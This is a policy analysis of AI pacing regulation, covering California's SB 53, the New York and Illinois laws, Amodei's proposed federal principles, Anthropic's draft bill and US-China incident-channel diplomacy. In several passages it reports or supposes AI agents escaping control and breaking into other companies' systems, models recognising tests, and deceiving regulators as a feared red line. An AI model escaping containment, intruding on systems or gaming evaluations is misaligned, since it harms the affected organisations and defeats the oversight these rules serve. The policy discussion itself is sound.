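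Wiener had already introduced SB 53 as a narrow bill on whistleblowers and public computing. After the report came out, he added disclosure rules based on it. Anthropic endorsed the bill, while OpenAI asked Newsom to let companies comply by following federal or European rules instead. Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year after the veto, and it took effect in January 2026.

| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, in force since 2026 |
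|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | Developers of models above 10²⁶ FLOP and $100 million | Developers of models above 10²⁶ FLOP, with most duties only for those with over $500 million in annual revenue |
| Before training | Secure the model, prepare a full shutdown, write a safety protocol | No separate conditions |
| Before release | No release if there is an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Publish a report on the model |
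| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
| Whistleblowers protected | Employees and contractors | Employees who work on the most serious risks |
| Highest fine | 10 percent of the cost of training compute, 30 percent for repeat violations | $1 million per violation |

For a model that cost $100 million in compute, SB 1047 would have allowed a fine of up to $10 million for a first violation, ten times the maximum under SB 53. An early version of SB 53 required audits, but legislators removed the requirement before passing the bill.

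SB 53 kept the idea of a written safety plan and made what had been a voluntary practice mandatory. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. They must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use only internally. Most earlier voluntary promises did not cover such models.

The whistleblower rules meet part of what *A Right to Warn* asked for in 2024. Large developers must give staff an anonymous way to report dangers internally and update them every month on the company's response. A company may not punish a protected employee for telling state or federal authorities about a specific and substantial danger. But the protection does not cover contractors or disclosures to the press, and it probably would not cover general fears about the race, like those Jacob Coxon published.

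### What New York and Illinois added

The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, much as SB 1047 would have. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed the ban and cut the highest fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. The final act mainly adds faster reporting to what SB 53 requires, giving companies 72 hours to report a critical incident. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, and New York has already opened registration for developers, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

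Illinois adopted the audit requirement that California had dropped. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), describes SB 315 as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits begin in 2028.

### Whether the state laws can delay anything

None of the three laws lets an official stop a training run or block a release. They can cause delay only indirectly. For example, if a company's published framework promises safeguards before a launch, California can fine it for launching without them. But the company writes the framework and can change it, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons. The fine is also small, at most $1 million per violation. Experts estimated that OpenAI's investigation of the July attack on Hugging Face used at least $4 million worth of computing.

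An early dispute over SB 53 showed how much depends on the wording of a company's own framework. In February 2026 The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's framework required for models with high hacking ability. OpenAI answered that the safeguards applied only if a model could also act on its own for long periods, but conceded that the wording was ambiguous.

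There is otherwise little public record of enforcement. Companies have published the required frameworks, but they send their summaries of internal risks to the state confidentially, and California does not have to publish its first anonymized report on incidents until 2027. The July attack fell below the law's threshold for mandatory reporting.

### Amodei's five principles

Anthropic had supported disclosure laws partly because stronger ones seemed out of reach. Amodei wrote in June 2026 that safety advocates had focused on measures that kept options open while nobody knew exactly what form AI's effects would take. That month, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* argued that transparency alone was no longer enough because AI was advancing so quickly. In his November 30 essay, Amodei set out five principles for a federal law.

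1. **Risk assessment.** A company assesses the risks each time it starts training a new frontier model or begins using one internally, and it discloses serious incidents.
2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies or licensed outsiders test frontier models. The government can block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk to the public is unacceptable.
3. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company has to host them, as Anthropic already does.
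4. **A speed limit.** A company waits before using a much more capable model to improve future ones.
5. **Pacing.** The government can block training or deployment if a model's capabilities cross set thresholds and safeguards have not improved to match.

According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), Amodei thinks only a law can ensure that all companies comply. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) explains that, in his view, a single company backing out of its promises could endanger the public.

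The blocking power goes further than SB 1047, which set conditions on training but banned only risky use and release. It also reverses Anthropic's position from 2024, when the company wanted California to act mainly after harm occurred. Amodei says officials should follow a defined process, to avoid arbitrary and secret decisions. Lifland supports the power but doubts that any process can avoid contested judgments, because the science of assessing these risks is too immature.

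### How the speed limit and pacing would work together

Amodei does not want to ban recursive self-improvement (RSI) outright, because much of it is mundane. For years, AI companies have used models to write data-filtering code or to make calculations on their chips more efficient. The other extreme is what Amodei calls "full RSI", in which a model builds its successor, which builds the next, without any person understanding the process. He thinks this would be dangerous, and that models cannot do it yet but may be able to soon.

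The law therefore needs to distinguish between the two, and Amodei would do this with the wait of 60 to 90 days. The wait limits how many times a year one model can help build the next. Even if AI could create a successor instantly, a 90-day wait would allow only about four generations a year, and a 60-day wait about six. Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait would allow 26. People could use the time between generations to study each new model.

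But a wait does not limit how much each generation improves on the last. Four large jumps in a year could be more dangerous than ten small ones. The two rules work better together, because the fifth principle would keep a model that jumped past a threshold out of use until its safeguards caught up.

Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety nonprofit, still considers Amodei's plan too weak. In Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), he argues that it would let companies get dangerously close to full self-improvement and would not stop progress from accelerating dramatically. Because model generations are only a few months apart, the outcome depends heavily on where the government sets the thresholds, which Amodei's outline does not specify.

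The same article describes a deeper objection from Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project. They argue that nobody can reliably determine how dangerous a particular model will be, so judging models one at a time could give companies a "stamp of approval" for continuing dangerously. Their colleague Lifland would rather cap the compute that companies use for AI research. Regulators can measure compute without predicting what a model will do, but a cap would also slow harmless research. Amodei's thresholds would interfere less with safe work if the tests were good, but models that recognize a test are difficult to test, which is a strong reason to doubt that the tests are good.

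### The bill Anthropic was circulating

On October 16, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. It would have let the government stop a model only if there was a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the risk had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have had to persuade a federal judge in Washington, D.C., to suspend a model, and no other agency could suspend one.

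In July, Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, had already introduced a stronger bill in the House, the FRONTIER Act. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, writes that both bills require outside evaluators, but Anthropic's draft would let the evaluators certify themselves, so companies might choose whoever asked the fewest questions. Anthropic's draft would also require the judge to consider how a blocking order might harm the developer and its users, but it did not mention the harm from leaving the model available. Hashim does credit the draft with better provisions on security, escapes and automated AI research.

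| | FRONTIER Act, July | Anthropic's draft, October | Amodei's essay, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could block a model | The government | A federal judge, if the Commerce Department asks | The government, through a defined process |
| Outside evaluators | Must meet standards | Certify themselves | Licensed testers and embedded evaluators |
| State frontier AI laws | Overridden | Overridden, with limits on state courts too | States can go further in most areas |

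Anthropic had some reason to want a judge involved. In June the administration had forced it to withdraw its two best models for nearly three weeks without publishing any test result to justify the order, and court review protects companies from that kind of decision. But if the government could act only when catastrophe was imminent, it might act too late, especially if a model improved quickly inside the company.

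The draft also conflicted with Anthropic's June statement that states should keep "full authority to legislate" unless there was a strong federal law. After the criticism, the company's head of federal affairs said that the language on state laws was "not precise enough" and that Anthropic would revise it. By November, Amodei wanted federal law to be a minimum that states could exceed in most areas. He also wrote that obeying the law should not protect a company from lawsuits over harm it carelessly causes, a view that Mowshowitz quotes and agrees with.

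Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, had called the October draft "pretty reasonable" and more than other frontier companies had done, though weaker than the FRONTIER Act. He also praised the November essay, but Common Dreams quotes him as saying that Anthropic "has to be judged on the basis of its actions." He proposed testing the company by writing the bill the essay describes and seeing whether Anthropic supports it.

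### Responses from companies and legislators

OpenAI has been friendlier to Congress than its latest essay suggests. *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) reports that in September OpenAI was the company most supportive of bipartisan talks in the Senate Commerce Committee. But Sam Altman also said that month that OpenAI would slow down without waiting for a law (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman*). On November 30, Altman and Greg Brockman responded to Amodei by calling for common standards among developers that keep competing. Punto Informatico's *Anche OpenAI propone di limitare la superintelligenza* notes that they did not mention legislation or government action.

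The speed limit Amodei seeks would quickly affect Google. Google DeepMind had credited Gemini's progress to self-improvement a day before his essay appeared (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*).

David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, called the proposal regulatory capture, meaning that a company shapes the rules to hurt its competitors. OhmyNews' *다리오 아모데이의 AI 속도조절론, 속내는 경쟁자 죽이기?* reports his claim that Anthropic's lobbyists want the law to cover models above 10²⁵ FLOP, about one-hundredth of the compute behind today's frontier models. He warned that a start-up that adapted an open model of that size would presumably face the same rules. But Anthropic's June framework would cover only developers that also have over $500 million in AI revenue or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research, according to The Decoder's *Dario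 Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. If the bill keeps that condition, it would exempt almost every start-up.

Several Democrats thought Amodei had asked for too little. Representative Greg Casar answered the November essay with "Blog posts are nice. Laws are better." The bill he and Senator Bernie Sanders introduced would ban superintelligence and also pause advanced AI development until Congress passed comprehensive rules. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reports that developers who broke the ban could face 20 years in prison.

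Others had responded to Amodei's September essay in the same way. The Tribune's *It doesn't go nearly far enough* (2026) reports that Representative Ro Khanna wanted to ban self-improving AI, with criminal penalties, and that his colleague Ted Lieu asked Amodei to certify that Anthropic could turn off its models. SB 1047 would have required that ability before training could begin.

Republican senators John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar have drafted their own bill on catastrophic risks, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*.

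### State laws, campaign money and the 2026 elections

Much of the industry wants Congress to replace state AI laws with one national rule, which is called preemption. In 2025 the House voted to bar states from regulating AI for ten years, without setting any federal safety rules. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. That December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal them.

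Supporters of preemption also spent heavily on elections. Leading the Future, a political group that can raise unlimited sums, raised $125 million in 2025, much of it from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and from Brockman and his wife. Brockman helped fund this campaign against state laws in the same election cycle in which he called for limits on superintelligence. The group's first target was Alex Bores, an author of the RAISE Act who was running for Congress. Meta planned to spend $65 million through its own groups, mainly on state races. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which backs candidates who support AI safety rules.

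The campaign spending seems to have achieved little. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, and Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) judged that the industry's campaign groups did poorly while groups favoring safety rules did well. AI did not seem to decide many races, so the result is weak evidence of what voters want from an AI law. Still, The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reports that Democratic victories and growing public concern have made safety legislation more likely.

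The elections also changed what AI companies can expect in return for accepting a federal law. The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft both offered them relief from state rules. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* reports that Democrats have largely resisted weakening the laws of California, New York and Illinois. Democrats will decide which bills reach a vote from January 2027.

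Trump, who has rejected calls for a slowdown, can still veto whatever Congress passes, and overriding him takes a two-thirds vote in both houses. The proposals from Amodei's essay most likely to pass soon are therefore three bills to tighten export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, not proposals about pacing. Lawmakers are negotiating to include the three bills in a defense bill that has to pass by the end of 2026.

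## Cooperation between the United States and China

An American law on pacing would not bind companies in China, which has the strongest developers outside the United States. The two governments have agreed that people must control the use of nuclear weapons, and in September 2026 they agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. Neither agreement limits how fast anyone develops AI. By late November the governments had not publicly explained what counts as an incident or who would receive the reports.

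### Official and unofficial contact

Diplomats call talks between governments Track 1. In Track 2, scientists, scholars and former officials meet without speaking for their governments. In Track 1.5, serving officials join these outside experts. Officials can make commitments, but the other side may treat anything they suggest as a concession. Scientists can speak more freely, but they cannot commit their governments to anything.

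Unofficial contact between the two countries has been steadier than official contact. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026) argues that joint research intensified under the second Trump administration while cooperation on policy broke down. Its examples include a dialogue between the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University that produced a shared glossary of AI terms. Both delegations at an October 2025 meeting on the digital economy accepted in a consensus text that AI poses risks no country can address alone (National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, 2025). They also called AI a core source of future economic competitiveness, which is why their governments find it hard to restrain.

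Negotiators were considering a permanent body with members from government, research institutes and industry, according to a South China Morning Post report cited in Choi's *미중, 선전 APEC계기 AI 협력 틀 구축 논의, 기술패권 경쟁 속 실무협의*.

### The scientists' red lines

The International Dialogues on AI Safety, which began in October 2023 at Ditchley Park in England, bring together leading researchers from China and the West. After the second meeting, in Beijing in March 2024, researchers including Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao signed a statement proposing five "red lines" for AI systems.

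- **Self-improvement.** No system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help.
- **Power.** No system should unduly increase its own power and influence.
- **Weapons.** No system should substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction.
- **Cyberattacks.** No system should be able to carry out, on its own, attacks that cause serious financial loss or similar harm.
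- **Deception.** No system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross the other lines.

The rule on self-improvement matters most for pacing because it covers building new systems of similar or greater ability, so it would directly restrict recursive self-improvement. The signers also wanted each government to register models and training runs above set thresholds. Later meetings in Venice and Shanghai called for states to prepare together for emergencies and for red lines that outsiders could verify.

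Neither government has adopted the five lines, but they now discuss some of the same dangers. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has named uncontrollable AI agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups as possible topics, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. The attack on Hugging Face and Claude Mythos's hacking ability gave officials other reasons to worry, so the overlap is weak evidence that the scientists persuaded them.

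### Geneva and the nuclear statement

President Biden and Xi Jinping announced the first official AI talks in November 2023, as *AI Safety in China #5* recounts. When the delegations met in Geneva the following May, the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese sent foreign policy specialists who wanted Washington to lift export controls. The American side called the talks "candid and constructive" and the Chinese side "in-depth, professional, and constructive", according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. The talks produced no agreement. China indicated that August that there would be a second round, as Geopolitechs' *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2024) reported, but none took place under Biden.

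Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping reached one specific agreement when they met in Peru in November 2024, affirming that people must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States had made that commitment on its own in 2022 and had pressed China to do the same, so only China's commitment was new.

This was the first limit on AI that the two governments accepted together, and it was unusually easy to accept. A state gains little by letting software start a nuclear war by mistake, whatever its rival does, so neither side had much reason to cheat and they could do without inspections. Slowing AI development is different because a country that breaks its promise could gain a lead.

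### How the talks resumed

Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, urged the incoming Trump team to continue the dialogue but found little interest. Interest grew in spring 2026, when alarm in both capitals over Mythos led officials to explore an emergency channel before Trump's visit to Beijing in May, according to *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) confirmed that the two presidents agreed during the visit to hold government talks on AI.

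Disagreements over scope and timing then delayed the talks. Choi reports that the first AI discussion eventually took place as part of trade negotiations in New York between Bessent and China's vice premier, He Lifeng. When Xi came to Washington in September, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China wanted the same, according to WVIA's *Trump and Xi strike cordial tone at summit amid underlying tensions* (2026).

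The agreement they announced is only a few lines long. According to the White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the countries "established" a Super Intelligence Dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November. They also agreed to set up "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". SI, short for "super intelligence", is Trump's preferred name for any kind of AI, so the wording does not limit the channel to superintelligent systems.

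China's account of the agreement is nearly identical to the White House's. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that the State Council announced an agreement on establishing a dialogue and on a channel for AI incidents. The White House said the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", but the Chinese text kept "AI". China's Foreign Ministry later added that the United Nations should have the central role in governing AI, with the dialogue with the United States alongside it. Neither the American nor the Chinese text of the agreement mentions the speed of AI development.

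### What the governments have set up since

Technical staff from both countries continued working on the details in October. On November 10 Bessent said the governments were establishing a direct channel to warn each other promptly about serious incidents. He also expected them to exchange best practices for "evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

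Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Xi called for closer coordination to keep AI under human control, according to the Chinese account in Xiong (2026), *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, which does not mention the incident channel. The next day Trump announced that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails". He gave no details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

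Bessent added that both presidents wanted a person involved in any major military operation that uses AI. This would go well beyond the nuclear statement, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement after the talks mentioned it.

| Agreement | Who announced it | What they left open |
|---|---|---|
| Human control of nuclear weapons, 2024 | Both governments | How either could check |
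| AI dialogue, September 2026 | Both governments | The agenda and who takes part |
| Incident channel, September 2026 | Both governments | What an incident is and who staffs the channel |
| Human involvement in major military operations, November 2026 | Bessent | Which operations are "major" and how much involvement is enough |
| "Joint guardrails", November 2026 | Trump | What the guardrails are |

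By late November, publicity about the channel had outpaced the work of making it function. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026) warns that leaders can easily create a channel without a process behind it. Both countries need agencies that can evaluate models, set thresholds and authorize a response, but American agencies often lose their leaders when a new president takes office.

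### The argument that slowing down helps China

Trump, the House speaker and the head of the Super Intelligence Force have all argued that a slowdown would help China overtake the United States. They worry that Chinese companies would keep going, and that China would then have the stronger models for hacking, weapons and industry. WVIA cites hundreds of billions in state-led Chinese funds and a national goal of bringing AI into 90 percent of key industrial sectors by 2030.

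Suppose American companies lead Chinese companies by seven months of progress at the current speed, the top of UK AISI's July estimate for hacking ability. If the American companies halve their speed and the Chinese companies do not, the lead shrinks by half a month every month and disappears after 14 months. By then the American companies have given up seven months of progress. With a gentler slowdown the lead would last longer, but they would still have given up seven months of progress by the time it was gone.

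On these assumptions, the United States can gain no more time for safety than the length of its lead over China. The extra year or two that Dario Amodei hoped for therefore also requires slowing China, through an agreement or export controls. By the same calculation, a six-week delay by every American company would use up only about a fifth of a seven-month lead.

Chinese progress may also depend partly on American progress. In April the White House accused Chinese developers of copying American models on an industrial scale by training on answers collected through thousands of fake accounts, according to Reuters' *White House Accuses China of Industrial-Scale Distilling of AI Models* (2026). China calls this common industry practice. If Chinese companies have fewer new American models to learn from, they may slow down too. If their speed fell by a quarter when the Americans halved theirs,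 the gap would take 28 months to close, and the Americans would gain 14 months instead of seven.

### How large the lead is

Chinese commentators think the gap between Chinese and American models is narrowing. Zhou Li (2026), in *From Technological Change to Global Governance*, notes that Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 came fourth of 189 models in a ranking by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, and that another Chinese model, GLM-5.3, scored higher than Mythos 5 on a test of reasoning about software flaws. Users can download both Chinese models and run them for a fraction of the price of comparable American models.

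Other evidence suggests a larger gap. In the July tests by the American and British governments, Kimi K3 was far behind the best models at building exploits. Zhou also compares Chinese models with GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.8, although OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra by then. Public rankings also leave out models that companies use only internally. The American lead is probably months rather than years, but nobody outside the companies can measure it well.

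The United States' small lead in AI does not help the talks. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations argues in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that China is close enough to believe it can catch up, so it has little reason to accept a limit that would lock in the US lead. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, however, thinks Trump's confidence in being ahead gives him more freedom to negotiate, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

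### Chip export controls

Export controls are the main way the United States can try to slow China's AI development without China's consent. Nvidia's H200, a second-tier chip, is the most advanced chip that Chinese companies can buy with a license. On November 16 the Commerce Department also restricted their remote access to advanced chips, which they had been renting in data centers abroad. Bessent said that China had ordered few H200s while it tried to develop its own chips, and that it was "probably many years behind", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

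If he is right about the chips, the controls could keep Chinese companies from taking full advantage of an American slowdown. But Chinese developers got within months of the frontier despite years of controls, so the controls have not given the United States a long lead in models. Asia Times (2026) reports that Chinese commentators expect further restrictions to speed up the country's efforts to become self-sufficient. Trump has similarly said that China will make the chips itself if it can't buy them.

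The controls also damage trust. China's foreign and commerce ministries both objected to the November rules, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Still, Xi met Trump three days after the rules came out and asked for more cooperation on AI risks. Unlike in Geneva, Beijing was evidently willing to discuss narrow dangers without first winning concessions on chips. A deal to slow down would require much more from Beijing, and the controls could be a real obstacle to reaching one.

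### What China says about AI risk

Some official publications now suggest that China's leaders fear losing control of AI, contrary to an assumption behind the claim that China would never slow down. In November 2026, the Communist Party's theory journal, Qiushi, published *How to Respond to the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance* under the name Qing Yuan. The essay warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an intelligence explosion AI could develop goals that conflict with human expectations and might even threaten human survival.

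Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment considers this the strongest warning about existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. A shorter version of the essay on Qiushi's website repeated the warning on November 27. But the essay also blames unnamed countries for unilateral export controls and for forming exclusive clubs outside the United Nations. Qing Yuan thinks these actions have eroded trust and held up work on military AI and joint risk assessment.

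An earlier commentary on Qiushi's website shows how Beijing can take the danger seriously without wanting a slowdown. *Who Takes the Blame if AI Gets Out of Control?* (Zhong Yan, 2026), about the Hugging Face attack, called loss of control a real risk and urged leading companies to proceed prudently and add guardrails. Zhong blamed American policy for paying too little attention to safety, and insisted that refusing to develop AI was not the answer. When Amodei proposed pacing in September, a Chinese government spokesperson dismissed the idea as unfair to Chinese competitors.

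China's binding AI rules mostly cover services offered to the public. Since 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment and register before releasing chatbots and similar services that can influence public opinion. The rules do not cover internal research and development. A government-backed safety framework from September 2025 discusses loss of control, but only as guidance. According to *AI Safety in China #24*, a senior Chinese legal scholar argued late that year that the central government should be able to pause the development of AI that poses existential risks. China thus has more legal control over releases than the United States does, but it has no public rule that limits the pace of training.

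The Qiushi essay is some evidence that influential people in China think an accident would hurt the winner of the race too, as in a trust dilemma. But it is not evidence that China would act on that belief, since China can publish a warning without giving anything up, and the warning also supports its case for a larger role in setting global rules.

### The case for agreement on narrow dangers

Xiao (2026), of Tsinghua University, argues in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that the two countries can cooperate in practical ways while they compete. The best candidates for cooperation are dangers that neither government can turn to its advantage. If a small group uses AI to make a pathogen, for example, the disease can spread in both countries, whichever one leads in AI. The leading country would lose little by sharing a way to test whether models help with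 such work, provided the test does not reveal how to build a better model.

Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* recommends starting with a short list of such technical problems. Red lines and limits on releases would come only after the two sides had rebuilt some trust, and talks on export controls would proceed separately. This order avoids a repeat of the mismatched agendas in Geneva, but it is slow, and the companies expect to automate AI research within a few years.

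Chatham House doubts that either side would now accept enforceable limits. Washington sees no reason to bind its own industry by treaty, and Beijing cannot accept outside access to confidential model weights and training. Better verification technology might ease Beijing's objection, but it would not change Washington's position. Chan also considers an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

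### What a hotline can do for pacing

The channel's clearest use is to keep an accident from looking like an attack. Suppose an American company's agents escape during a test and break into a Chinese electricity company. Chinese engineers would see hundreds of coordinated intruders working from American servers. If the US government called within the hour and identified the agents and the addresses they were using, China could block them and would have some reason to believe that nobody had ordered the intrusion. Without the call, China might retaliate, and neither government would be likely to slow its AI work during a cyber conflict.

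Accident reports could also change how each government sees the race. In the two-company example, a government might conclude from them that winning carelessly is worth 2 rather than 4. But slowing down also requires enough confidence that the rival will do the same, and an accident report contains no information about the rival's next training run. The channel provides no way to inspect a data center, stop a run or penalize a violation.

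Cooperation also depends on what governments learn from companies. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both countries would first have to require major AI companies to report serious incidents, then agree on how serious an incident must be before they tell each other. The United States has no such federal requirement, so if OpenAI's agents had broken into a Chinese company instead of Hugging Face, the Chinese government might have learned of it before the US government did.

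Even a government that knows about an accident may hesitate to report it, because a full account would reveal what its most advanced models can do and how weak their containment is. Triolo thinks the channel's survival depends on how well the two sides protect such information. Existing crisis lines have failed simply because one side would not talk. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defense minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

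The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963. In 1971 they agreed to notify each other immediately of any unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and could lead to war. The AI channel still lacks a comparable definition of which incidents to report. These agreements lowered the risk of a misunderstanding, but the Soviet arsenal still grew roughly tenfold between 1963 and 1986. Separate agreements in 1972 set the first limits on long-range missiles, and each side could check the other's compliance by satellite.
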